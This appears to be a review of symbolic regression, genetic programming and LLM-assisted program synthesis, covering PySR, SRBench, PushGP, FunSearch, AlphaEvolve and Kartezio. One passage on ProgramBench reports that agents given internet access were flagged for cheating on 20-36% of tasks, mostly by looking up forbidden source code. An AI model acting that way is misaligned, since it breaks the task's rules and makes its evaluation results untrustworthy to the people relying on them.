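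The best-known result of the next two decades came from Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson in 2009. They tracked the motion of oscillators and pendulums, including a chaotic double pendulum, and searched the data for quantities that stay constant, such as energy. A trivial formula such as "7" also stays constant, so they scored each formula by whether its derivatives correctly predicted how the measured variables change relative to one another. The search found energy laws, though people had chosen the variables and designed a score that favours conserved quantities. Their software, Eureqa, made symbolic regression practical for noisy data. It later became a closed commercial product, and Cranmer writes that scientists have largely stopped using it.

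Cranmer's PySR is a free replacement. With the settings in Cranmer's description, it runs 40 populations of 1,000 formulas in parallel and attempts 300,000 changes to each population per round, or 12 million in total. Good formulas then migrate between populations. Only 1% of the changes are crossovers, compared with 90% in the standard version that Zhang and colleagues use, so PySR relies almost entirely on mutation. Each new formula replaces the oldest one in its population instead of the worst, which keeps a formula that does well early from taking over too quickly. PySR also accepts some harmful mutations, especially early in a round.

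After each round, PySR simplifies the formulas and fits their constants. It doesn't simplify after every mutation, because the search can reach some useful formulas only through a redundant one. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives x × x − x × y. To control bloat, PySR penalizes formulas whose size is already common in the population, which keeps both short and long candidates in the search.

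PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each size, and the user can choose among them. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes how PySR recommends one. PySR scores each formula by the drop in the natural logarithm of the error from the previous formula on the list, divided by the number of nodes added, and recommends the formula with the highest score. If going from three nodes to five cuts the error from 1 to 0.01, the five-node formula scores 4.6 / 2 = 2.3. If four more nodes only cut the error to 0.009, the nine-node formula scores about 0.03, so PySR recommends the five-node formula.

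Users also supply a good deal of knowledge by choosing the operations, limiting the size of exponents, forbidding combinations such as a sine inside a sine, and giving less weight to rows with larger measurement errors. Cranmer argues that the right definition of "simple" depends on the field, since a function that is routine in particle physics may look bizarre to someone who studies fluids.

### A law of astronomy from 26 rows

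Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, tested 25 symbolic regression methods on twelve small scientific tables, some with original measurements and some with generated data. The smallest was Kepler's, with six rows. The methods recovered only one of the laws in their original form. This was Henrietta Leavitt's law, published in 1912, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of the period of their pulsation. The table had 26 rows, and a quarter of them were for testing. A system called ITEA, which evolves formulas by mutation alone, found

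brightness = −0.94 × log P

where P is the period and both columns are on a standard scale. The sign is negative because astronomers give brighter stars lower numbers. The formula had an R² of 0.97, where R² is the share of the variation in the output that a formula accounts for. A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because people had selected the two relevant columns and put them on a standard scale. One column probably also contained log P already. Aldeia and colleagues give the formula's size as three nodes, but a multiplication, a constant, a logarithm and a variable make four, and they count functions as nodes in their other formulas. Leavitt had already taken the difficult step of thinking of the logarithm, so ITEA probably only had to find a straight line, which ordinary regression would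 also have found.

Kepler's table shows how a formula can fit nearly perfectly and still be wrong. The closest match to Kepler's law had an R² of 1.00 after rounding:

period = 1.98 × tanh(0.66 × a − 0.56) + 0.78

Here a is the orbit's radius, again on a standard scale. Because tanh levels off for large inputs, this formula implies a maximum time for a planet to orbit the Sun, about 37 years if the scaling used all six planets. Uranus, which nobody had discovered in Kepler's time, takes 84. With six rows and freely adjustable constants, many kinds of formula fit, and a preference for short ones was not enough to single out the right one.

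### What SRBench found

Until 2018, the field had no standard data sets or methods for comparison, so researchers who proposed a new method generally chose their own, according to *Where are we now?* (2018). That paper was the first edition of what became SRBench, a public benchmark that has since had two more editions.

| Edition | Data sets | Symbolic regression methods | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
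| 2018 | 94 | 4 | 10 |
| 2021 | 252 | 14 | 7 |
| 2025 | 24 | 25 | none |

In the first edition, the symbolic methods did well against gradient boosting, a strong standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They were also among the slowest methods tested.

The second edition, *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), used two kinds of problem. On tables with no known formula, the best methods combined genetic programming with either fitting constants or using each formula's outputs to guide the search. Virgolin and Pissis report that one such system, Operon, was the most accurate, while another, GP-GOMEA, found shorter formulas that were reasonably accurate. The other problems had known formulas, most of them equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Without noise, the system AI Feynman recovered the exact formula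 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the next best. It lost this lead when the benchmark added random errors to the outputs, and evolutionary and deep-learning methods then performed about equally well.

There is reason for some caution about the 53%. AI Feynman's developers had assembled the Feynman equations as a test set. Cranmer objects that the data include the physical constants, which the original discoverers had to find along with the equation. Other researchers pointed out that the input values were drawn from convenient uniform ranges, unlike real measurements. The tables without known formulas had a different weakness, since about half were variations on a single artificial problem.

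The 2025 edition cut the number of data sets to 24 to avoid such repetition, and ran every method 30 times on each. Half of the data sets are the scientific tables that include Leavitt's and Kepler's. On the other half, which have no known formula, no method was best on every table, and some generally weak methods came first on particular ones. The leading group included the genetic programming systems Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, and most methods in the group fit constants separately. But the ranking uses each method's best result out of 30 on the test rows, which a real user could not identify without knowing the answers.

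Average results on the same twelve tables are much worse. Zhang and colleagues ran plain genetic programming on them and got a median R² of 0.82 on the training rows but only 0.60 on new ones. Aldeia and colleagues also had to fix bugs in most of the programs, few of which are still maintained. Specialised data can be even harder. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a separate test in which most of the 12 methods did poorly on 28 data sets from cosmology and particle astrophysics.

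### Why the search has no general shortcut

Virgolin and Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can find the best formula for every table in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof converts a problem already known to be NP-hard into a table.

The puzzle is the unbounded subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some given whole numbers can be added up to reach a target exactly, with each used any number of times. With 6, 10 and 15, for instance, 31 is possible (6 + 10 + 15) but 29 is not. With many large numbers, the puzzle becomes intractable in the worst case.

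A table with a single row turns the puzzle into symbolic regression. The inputs are 6, 10 and 15, the output is 29, and the only operation allowed is addition. Every formula is a sum of input variables, possibly repeated, such as x₁ + x₁ + x₂. A formula with zero error exists only if the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

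Real systems allow arbitrary constants, which would make this table trivial, since the formula "29" fits it. Virgolin and Pissis therefore add a second row in which all the inputs and the output are zero. Any nonzero constant added to the formula would produce an error on that row, so the puzzle is as hard as before. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) argues that their approach has a notable limitation and uses a different proof to conclude that symbolic regression is NP-hard.

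The result matters less for small scientific tables than its name suggests, because it concerns the worst case and this proof needs tables with more and more columns. If the number of columns is fixed, known algorithms can solve the subset sum puzzle efficiently, and Kepler's table has only one input column. The proof does rule out a method that is fast and always finds the best formula, so every practical system either restricts the formulas it considers or gives up the guarantee of finding the best one.

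### When noise hides the formula

Even unlimited computing power would not help if the measurements are too noisy. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) estimated where this limit lies in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*. Their argument uses description length and measures errors relative to their likely size. The true formula takes longer to write down than a trivial one, such as "the output is always 3", but it leaves smaller errors to describe.

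For N rows, the two descriptions are equally long when

(N/2) · ln(1 + V/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2) · ln N

The left side is how much the true formula shortens the description of the errors. V is the variance of the formula's output over the range of the measurements, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The right side is the extra length needed to write the true formula down. Δ is the extra length of the formula itself, in units of about 1.44 bits, and k is the number of constants it contains. As the noise grows, V/s² shrinks and the left side falls towards zero, while the right side stays the same. Beyond some level of noise, the trivial formula is the better description of the data.

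For a formula with three constants and Δ = 15 (about 22 bits), the noise limit with 25 rows is about 0.55 times the variation that the law produces in the output. The limit rises to 1.4 times that variation with 100 rows and 3 times with 400. More rows always raise the limit, and enough rows can raise it above any noise level. These figures are upper bounds, because some third formula may overtake the true one at a lower noise level than the trivial formula does.

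Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues checked this by generating 40 data sets of 100 rows from a known formula at each noise level. When the noise was below about 0.6, the true formula was always the best description of the data. Between about 0.6 and 2, whether it was the best depended on chance differences between data sets. Above 2, it almost never was, and above 3 most of the formulas their program considered plausible were trivial or very simple. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) adds that several quite different formulas can describe the data about equally well near the limit, so a scientist who receives only the top formula may not realise how uncertain it is.

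The claim that no method can do better holds for a learner with no further information. Δ depends on how plausible the learner finds the true formula before seeing the data. In these experiments, plausibility came from how often each operation occurs in a collection of published equations. A physicist who knows which units must match would consider far fewer formulas. If that knowledge cut Δ from 15 to 5, the limit for 100 rows would rise from 1.4 to 2.2.

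### Neural networks on the same data

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained a small neural network on their data sets, which had between 25 and 400 rows. When noise was high, the network predicted new rows as well as the formula search did, because noise caused nearly all of the error. With little noise, the formula search recovered the true formula and predicted as accurately as the noise allowed. The network's error stopped falling as noise decreased, because errors in interpolating between the measured points remained. This comparison favours the search, because the data came from short formulas.

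Symbolic regression can also be combined with neural networks. It works poorly with many variables, which neural networks handle well, so researchers first train a network and then look for a formula that approximates part of it. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues did this with graph neural networks trained on the movements of particles. One component of the network takes two particles at a time and computes a "message", and the network adds up the messages each particle receives, just as the forces on a particle add up. When the researchers fitted formulas to the messages, they recovered the force laws. They also used this procedure to find a previously unknown empirical law in astronomical data.

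It worked because the network was designed to model forces between pairs of objects. Tan and colleagues contrast it with a 2025 study of transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, that had learned to predict planetary motion. The transformers' predictions were accurate, but the formulas extracted from them were not Newton's law of gravitation and differed from one sample to another.

Tan and colleagues tried the method on an LLM with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing part of three of its 28 layers with formulas from PySR. Each part takes 1,536 numbers as input, far too many for symbolic regression, so they first compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight. The model ran 8.3% faster, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.62 to 13.76. The compression caused almost all of this increase, and the formulas accounted for only 0.03 of the increase.

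### Language models in the search

An LLM can also propose formulas directly. An ordinary optimiser then fits the constants, and the best attempts go back into the prompt. Famous laws are a poor test of this method because an LLM may recognise them from its training data.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by using genetic programming to find the formulas and LLMs only to write the code that selects parents. Eight models each wrote ten versions of this code from a description of the task, with no feedback on how well they worked. On the training rows, the best version, by Kimi K2.5, reached a median R² of 0.88, slightly above the 0.86 of lexicase selection, a human-designed method. On new rows, lexicase selection scored 0.64 and tournament selection 0.60. Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions averaged 0.59, the highest of any LLM. The best single version, by GPT-5.4, reached 0.64, but it was chosen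 as the best of all 80 versions by its score on those same rows.

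## Evolving short programs from test cases, with random changes and with language models

Besides formulas, genetic programming can evolve more general programs, with loops, conditions and several types of data. For these, the user supplies test cases instead of a table of measurements, each an input with its correct output. Researchers have mostly tested this on programming exercises for beginners.

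### Two collections of exercises

Until 2015 researchers tested their systems on toy problems or on narrow tasks with specially made instructions. Helmuth and Spector (2015) then published a common collection of 29 problems, now known as PSB1. According to *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023), the problems come from introductory textbooks and programming competitions and suit the average beginner. A run succeeds only if the evolved program passes every training case and every case in a separate test set. Because evolution depends on chance, researchers usually run it 100 times per problem and count the successes.

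Six years later, success rates on some of these problems were too high to leave much room for improvement, while no system had ever solved a few of the others. Helmuth and Kelly (2021) therefore published 25 harder problems in *PSB2*, taken from programming challenge websites and their own college courses. They left out any problem that their system solved in more than 60% of runs. This filter lowers the scores of genetic programming but not necessarily those of other methods.

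One of the 25 problems is Fizz Buzz. The input is a whole number from 1 to a million. The program must return "FizzBuzz" if the number is divisible by both 3 and 5, "Fizz" if it is divisible only by 3, "Buzz" if it is divisible only by 5, and otherwise the number as text. So 9 gives "Fizz", 10 gives "Buzz", 30 gives "FizzBuzz" and 7 gives "7". Instead of this description, the learner gets 200 input-output pairs, including some awkward cases that Helmuth and Kelly added on purpose.

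### A language in which every program runs

In an ordinary programming language, a random change to a program usually stops it from running. PushGP, the system that Helmuth and Kelly used, avoids this problem by evolving programs in a language called Push. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, such as integers, text and true-or-false values. A stack is a pile of values in which only the top ones are accessible. Each instruction takes its inputs from the tops of the stacks and puts its result on the stack for that result's type. If an input is missing, Push skips the instruction.

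Five instructions can test whether a number is divisible by 3:

input, 3, remainder, 0, equals

If the input is 9, the first two instructions put 9 and 3 on the integer stack. "Remainder" replaces them with 0, the remainder when 9 is divided by 3. The next instruction adds another 0, and "equals" takes both zeros and puts "true" on the true-or-false stack. If a mutation deletes the 3, "remainder" has only one integer and does nothing, so "equals" compares 9 with 0 and returns "false". This answer is wrong, but the program still runs, so it gets a score.

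Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, used a version of PushGP that relies entirely on mutation. It inserts a random instruction next to each existing one with a probability of 9%, then deletes instructions at a rate that keeps the average length the same. A program with 30 instructions gains and loses about three.

### Choosing parents one test case at a time

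The usual way to select parents is to add up each program's errors and prefer the lowest total. This can go wrong, as it does in Fizz Buzz. The table gives the errors of four simple programs on four cases, where the error is the number of characters one would have to change, add or delete in the program's output to make it correct.

| Program | 9 → Fizz | 10 → Buzz | 30 → FizzBuzz | 7 → 7 | Total |
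|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns "Fizz" | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Always returns "Buzz" | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Always returns "zz" | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Returns the number as text | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 16 |

The last program has the worst total, so it would lose a tournament against any of the others. But it gives the right answer for 8 of every 15 numbers, and a complete solution must include what it does.

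*Lexicase selection* compares programs on one test case at a time instead of adding up their errors. For each parent, it puts the test cases in a new random order. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one program is left. If several survive all the cases, it picks one at random.

If 7 comes first in the order, only the program that returns the number as text survives, so it becomes the parent. If 9 comes first, "Fizz" is selected, and if 10 comes first, "Buzz" is. If 30 comes first, "Fizz" and "Buzz" tie, and since they also tie on 7, the choice depends on whether 9 or 10 comes earlier. Over all orders, "Fizz" and "Buzz" are each selected 3/8 of the time and the number program 1/4 of the time. Lexicase selection never picks the "zz" program because it is never best on any case, even though its total is better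 than the number program's.

The population therefore keeps programs that each do part of the task, and mutation can build on any of them. A program that is fairly close on every case but exactly right on none tends to disappear, even if one more change would make it correct.

A variant called down-sampled lexicase selection uses a random quarter of the training cases in each generation, so it can run four times as many generations with the same amount of computation. Hernandez and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the variant solved 17 of the 25 PSB2 problems, compared with 13 for the standard method.

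### Few examples, many programs

PushGP has improved considerably since 2015. Helmuth and Kelly report that it at first solved 22 of the 29 PSB1 problems at least once, with an average of 23 successes in 100 runs. By 2021 it had solved 25, and the average had risen to 42. On one problem, averaging a list of numbers, successes rose from 16 to 97. On PSB2, PushGP at first solved 13 problems, with an average of 10 successes in 100 runs. In the 2025 experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, it solved 17, with an average of about 18.

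The 2025 runs had populations of 1,000 programs and lasted up to 1,200 generations, so one run could test 1.2 million programs. With 200 training cases, a quarter of them in use at a time, a run of that length would execute programs about 60 million times. PushGP solved Fizz Buzz in 82 of 100 runs, so a solution usually took only one or two runs. But it solved each of four other problems only once in 100 runs, so finding one solution to such a problem requires testing on the order of 100 million programs.

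This is many more programs than the two or three versions a human programmer might write, but far fewer than exhaustive search would have to go through before it reached any long enough to solve Fizz Buzz. Helmuth and Kelly also mention a comparison in which FlashFill and another system that does not use evolution were much faster than genetic programming but did much worse on PSB1.

The number of examples matters less than one might expect. When Hernandez and colleagues reduced the training cases from 200 to 50, PushGP solved 14 problems instead of 17, and its successes on Fizz Buzz fell from 82 to 66. On one problem, Square Digits, its successes rose from 0 to 15, a change too big to be chance, with no obvious cause. Fifty examples are very few for machine learning, but still more than a spreadsheet user is likely to type.

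Some evolved programs pass every training case but fail on new ones. Helmuth and Kelly noticed this most often on problems with a true-or-false output, where a program can easily give the right answer for the wrong reason. They included only one such problem in PSB2, which is to evaluate a logical expression. PushGP solved it in 6 of 100 runs with 200 cases and in 1 of 100 with 50.

### Why longer programs are hard to evolve

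Changing one instruction in a short program usually ruins it. In a long program, a change is more likely to have no effect on the output, which doesn't help evolution either, because selection acts only on differences in output. In Fizz Buzz, a mutation that doubled the number just before the test for divisibility by 3 would never change the result of that test.

*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured how often this happens on one of John Koza's early problems. The task was to find a program that generates the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two, from its first 20 members. Programs were built from small whole numbers, the position in the sequence, addition, subtraction, multiplication and an instruction that looks up one of the program's own earlier answers. About 47% of runs with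 a population of 50,000 found a solution within 50 generations, compared with 1.3% of runs with a population of 2,000. A run with the larger population can test up to 2.5 million programs to fit 20 examples.

Langdon let ten runs continue for 1,000 generations with no limit on size and took one tree from each. The trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes. Langdon then added 1 to the value calculated at each node, one node at a time, and checked whether the tree's final output changed. The output stayed the same in 99.7% of about 9.7 million tests. Replacing the value with a random integer had almost the same effect as adding 1.

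The influence of a change fell exponentially with its distance from the output, roughly as

e^(−d/3) to e^(−d/5)

where d is the number of levels the change has to pass through. Taking the middle of this range, e^(−d/4), about 8% of changes get through ten levels, 0.7% through twenty and 0.005% through forty.

Changes disappear because most operations lose information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so the result doesn't show which numbers were added. Of the changes in these trees that stopped at the same place in all 20 cases, about a fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero. The rest stopped at the lookup instruction, usually because it was returning a default value anyway.

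These trees are an extreme case because, after 1,000 generations without a size limit, they consisted largely of padding. In a program of the same depth where every part did useful work, more changes would presumably reach the output. But *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022) also found that many mutations had little or no effect on the fitness of randomly generated polynomials, which evolution had not padded. Langdon argues that information loss has the same effect in software generally. Programmers often welcome this robustness, but it also means that an improvement deep inside an evolving program may not raise its fitness.

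Langdon (2024) suggests evolving many small trees instead of one deep one, so that most of the code stays close to the point where fitness is measured. The effects of a change would then have less distance to travel, but someone would have to find a way to score the small parts.

### GPT-4o on the same problems

LLMs write programs without evolving them. The first comparisons with genetic programming used GitHub Copilot, an LLM tool for programmers. Hernandez and colleagues report that it solved 15 of the 25 PSB2 problems in a 2022 study and 20 in a 2024 one. But Copilot received English descriptions of the tasks and genetic programming received only examples, so they were solving different problems.

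Hernandez and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4o with the examples alone, with the description alone, and with both. They made 100 separate requests for each task with each prompt and ran PushGP 100 times per task. Each request produced one program, which GPT-4o could not test or correct. The table shows the results with 200 training cases. The averages cover all 25 tasks.

| | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
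|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| Average success rate | 18% | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Fizz Buzz | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greatest common divisor | 14% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Fuel Cost | 56% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle Character | 75% | 9% | 100% | 99% |
| Leaders | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With examples alone, the two methods succeed on different tasks. GPT-4o does well when the examples suggest a familiar exercise, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Fuel Cost is harder to recognise from examples. The program has to divide each number in a list by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results, so [6, 9, 14] gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. GPT-4o almost never found a correct program from 200 examples, but it always wrote one from the description. PushGP found one from examples in more than half of its runs. An earlier study by the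 same group also found that GPT-4o did best on problems that often appear online.

Together the two methods solved 23 of the 25 tasks. The paper's subtitle, "No Clear Winners", is too generous to genetic programming. Given only the description, GPT-4o scored zero on all eight tasks whose output is a decimal number or a list, and did very well on most of the others. One of the eight, Leaders, asks for every number in a list that is at least as large as all the numbers to its right. That takes a few lines of Python, yet GPT-4o failed in all 600 attempts across the three prompts and two numbers of training cases. These failures are more likely due to differences in rounding or output format than to an inability to write the programs. Another task, Coin Sums, requires the program to return four separate numbers of coins. GPT-4o never succeeded with the description or the examples alone but succeeded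 in 76% of attempts with both, perhaps because the examples showed the expected format.

The comparison favoured GPT-4o in one respect. Hernandez and colleagues write that a fair test would also equalise computing resources, including those used for training, but they left this for later work. PushGP starts from random instructions, while the model behind the first version of Copilot had about 12 billion parameters and had been trained on 159 gigabytes of code from 54 million public repositories.

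GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. Problems for beginners are a poor test of these newer models, and researchers now ask them to write whole applications.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) is such a test. An agent, meaning an LLM that can use a computer's command line, receives a finished program and its user documentation. It can run the program any number of times but cannot read its code or access the internet. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code.

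Here the learner chooses its own examples. It tries an input, sees what the program returns, forms a hypothesis and tries another input. According to *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task revision of the benchmark by the company Vetto, the four leading agents that Yang and colleagues analysed spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program. The documentation supplies much of the rest of the specification, so the agents learn partly from examples and partly from a description.

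Hidden tests then compare the new program with the original, with a median of 770 tests per task. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested resolved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, at an average cost of $3.81 per task. GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475, so some of the low scores may come from agents that stopped early.

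Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that by October Claude Opus 5.5 had resolved 37 of the 200 tasks (18.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 70.5% of the tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, expects models to score close to the maximum by the end of 2027.

The originals are open-source projects, so their code may have been in the models' training data, and an agent might partly remember a program instead of working it out. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making the models write in a different language from the original. The scores of two Claude Opus models fell noticeably, those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. This doesn't settle the question, since a model that remembers a program could also translate it. When the agents had internet access, a panel of LLM judges flagged the three stronger models tested for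 cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source code, which the instructions had forbidden. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a similar benchmark that the research group Epoch AI released in June 2026.

Even with these doubts, the programs are far beyond anything that random mutation has produced. A single PushGP run can test 1.2 million programs and still fail at a beginner's exercise. The agents in the May test averaged between 15 and 475 calls per task to write their versions of whole applications.

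### Evolution with a language model in place of random mutation

An LLM can also read the selected programs and write new versions of them within the evolutionary loop. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a well-known example, FunSearch, in *Nature*.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points to choose from, and lines wrap around from 2 to 0. The problem is to choose as many points as possible. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

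The LLM wrote a short function that gives each point a priority, instead of writing out the 512 points itself. A fixed program written by people then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line. The function's score was the number of points in the resulting set. Nobody knew the right output, so a program that could check and count the points took the place of input-output examples.

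AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, extends this from single functions to whole files of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an LLM that produces variations of the better programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores them. AlphaEvolve's developers say that it needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch used millions. If so, a proposal from a strong LLM is far more useful than a random change. One likely reason is that an LLM can change several distant parts of a program together, while random mutation would have to get each part right separately, and the score might not improve until all of them were right.

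A program changed by an LLM may not run, a problem that Push avoids. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes one remedy for a small domain-specific language. The system checks each new program's syntax, primitives and data types. If it finds a fault, it sends the LLM a description of the fault and prompts it again, up to five times. If the LLM keeps failing, the system switches to a second model.

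People still have to supply a good deal for the search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a method of computing on encrypted data, lists task-specific instructions from an expert, an initial program and an evaluator. After each round, only correct, high-scoring programs return to the population. To keep the programs varied, the system can evolve several separate populations or keep good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones.

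The evaluator is often the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. If the score omits a requirement, programs that violate it can still score well. Cap sets suit the method because a set can be checked quickly and without human judgement. If only a person could judge the results, the loop would have to wait for that person thousands of times.

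AlphaEvolve is not open source, but several groups have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and beat the two other open systems on six of nine problems with the same budget. It did well with LLMs whose parameters anyone can download, so the approach does not require the largest private models. However, even these LLMs were pretrained on an enormous collection of human-written code, which PushGP does not need.

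## Evolved programs for images and video games

A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike the letters, numbers and atoms that were the inputs in the cases so far. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and nearly all of them can change if the object moves slightly or the light dims. A short program that did arithmetic on individual pixels would have little chance of coping with such changes. Researchers who evolve programs for pictures therefore mostly supply operations that work on whole pictures, such as "blur" or "find edges".

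### Outlining cells under a microscope

Biologists who want to count or measure cells need an outline of each one, including cells that touch. Neural networks can draw these outlines, but only after a person has outlined many cells by hand as training data. *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation* (Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) presents Kartezio, a system that needs far fewer hand-outlined images. It evolves programs built from a library of 42 standard image operations.

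Kartezio uses *Cartesian genetic programming*, which Julian Miller proposed in 1999. A program is a grid of nodes, in recent systems usually a single row, and each node applies one operation to the results of earlier nodes. A list of whole numbers describes the entire grid. For each node, it gives the operation, the nodes that supply the inputs, and any settings. One more number says which node's result is the output. Here is a small program of this kind:

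| Node | Operation | Takes its input from | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red part of the picture | – | – |
| 2 | Green part of the picture | – | – |
| 3 | Subtract | 1 and 2 | – |
| 4 | Blur | 3 | 5 pixels wide |
| 5 | Find edges | 2 | – |
| 6 | Keep only the bright pixels | 4 | Brightness above 128 |

If the output is node 6, the system works backwards and finds that this node depends on nodes 4, 3, 2 and 1. Node 5 is inactive, so mutations can change it without affecting the result. If a later mutation makes node 6 take its input from node 5 instead of node 4, the edge-finder becomes active. Every list of numbers in the permitted range gives a program that runs, as in Push. The number of nodes is fixed, so the programs cannot bloat as trees do.

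Kartezio's evolutionary loop is simpler than the one for formulas because it uses only one parent and no crossover. Each round, it makes five mutated copies of the parent, and the best of the six programs becomes the next parent. A run with 30 nodes and 20,000 rounds tests about 100,000 programs.

People also choose the last step, which evolution cannot change. This is usually the *watershed*, an old method for separating touching objects. It treats the picture as a landscape, floods it from several starting points, and draws borders between objects where the floods meet. The evolved program only has to supply a map of which pixels belong to cells and a starting point inside each cell.

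### Three pictures or 89

Cortacero and colleagues trained Kartezio on 89 pictures of nerve cells and tested it on 11 others. A cell counted as found if the overlap between the program's outline and the human-drawn one was at least half of their combined area. The score is the number of cells found divided by the total of found cells, missed cells and false detections. A program that finds 94 of 100 cells and outlines six things that are not cells scores 94/106, or 0.89.

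This was Kartezio's best score. Cellpose, a neural network for outlining cells, scored 0.91 after training on all 89 pictures. Two other networks, StarDist and Mask R-CNN, did worse. On average, Kartezio matched StarDist after training on three pictures and Mask R-CNN after six. *Defining the boundaries* (2023), a review of the field, also describes Kartezio as comparable to these three networks and stresses how few pictures it needs.

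The comparison has two weaknesses. The 0.89 is the best score on the test pictures among many runs, and a user without the right answers could not have picked out that run. The networks were also trained on all 89 pictures, so their scores do not show how they would have done with three or six. In a second test, on tumour tissue, Kartezio trained on 12 pictures and beat Cellpose's general-purpose model, which scored 0.605 but had not been trained on this tissue.

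A few pictures can also contain a lot of information. One training set of only five pictures showed 45 cells, and hand-drawn outlines labeled every pixel as inside or outside a cell. Five pictures were still not quite enough, since under a stricter rule for overlap the programs averaged 0.98 on the training pictures and 0.83 on new ones.

Kartezio's programs are small and fast. One applies four operations before the watershed and takes a hundredth of a second per picture on a laptop. They can also be readable. A program for finding tumours subtracts one colour channel from another to remove immune cells, blurs the result, detects edges, and discards whatever lies outside the area of interest. Cortacero and colleagues warn that not every evolved program will be this easy to follow.

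Neural networks can now learn from as few pictures as evolved programs can, because researchers start from a network already trained on a very large collection of pictures. One such network, Meta's Segment Anything, outlines objects of all kinds. *CellSeg1* (2024) adapted it to cells using a single labelled picture and reached an average score of 0.81 on 19 data sets, about as good as models trained on more than 500 pictures. The current version of Cellpose also starts from Segment Anything. Its documentation calls the model's ability to handle new kinds of picture "superhuman", and *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) treats it as one of the two leading models.

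Both methods can now learn from very few labelled cells, and both rely on knowledge from elsewhere. The networks get it from a huge collection of pictures, while Kartezio gets it from operations that researchers developed over decades. *Have I Solved This Before?* (2026) continues the work on evolved programs of this kind and looks at how to draw on similar problems from the past.

### Recognising pictures from a few of each kind

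Classifying a picture means naming what it shows, which requires more than an outline. In *Learning and Sharing*, Bi, Xue and Zhang (2020) evolved programs for 12 small classification tasks involving faces, facial expressions, textures and objects. Most tasks had 5 to 25 training pictures per class, all greyscale and at most 64 pixels wide.

The evolved program turns the picture into a few hundred numbers, from which a standard classifier learns to predict the class. Its primitives include filters and three *descriptors* (SIFT, HOG and LBP), which are hand-designed methods for summarising edges or textures. The system works on two related tasks at once and evolves one part of the program for both. It tests about 15,000 programs for each pair of tasks.

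The table compares the evolved programs with the best of the three descriptors used alone and with two neural networks, LeNet and InceptionV3. LeNet is a small network trained only on the task's pictures. InceptionV3 had already been trained on a large collection of photographs.

| Task | Training pictures | Evolved program | Best descriptor alone | LeNet | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
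| 38 faces | 380 | 99% | 68% | 55% | 66% |
| 10 textures | 200 | 94% | 75% | 56% | 56% |
| 24 textures | 480 | 99% | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 31 office objects | 155 | 59% | 49% | 34% | 48% |
| 10 objects | 100 | 93% | 93% | 96% | 91% |
| 2 facial expressions | 50 | 88% | 87% | 92% | 61% |
| 8 facial expressions | 800 | 46% | 23% | 41% | 21% |

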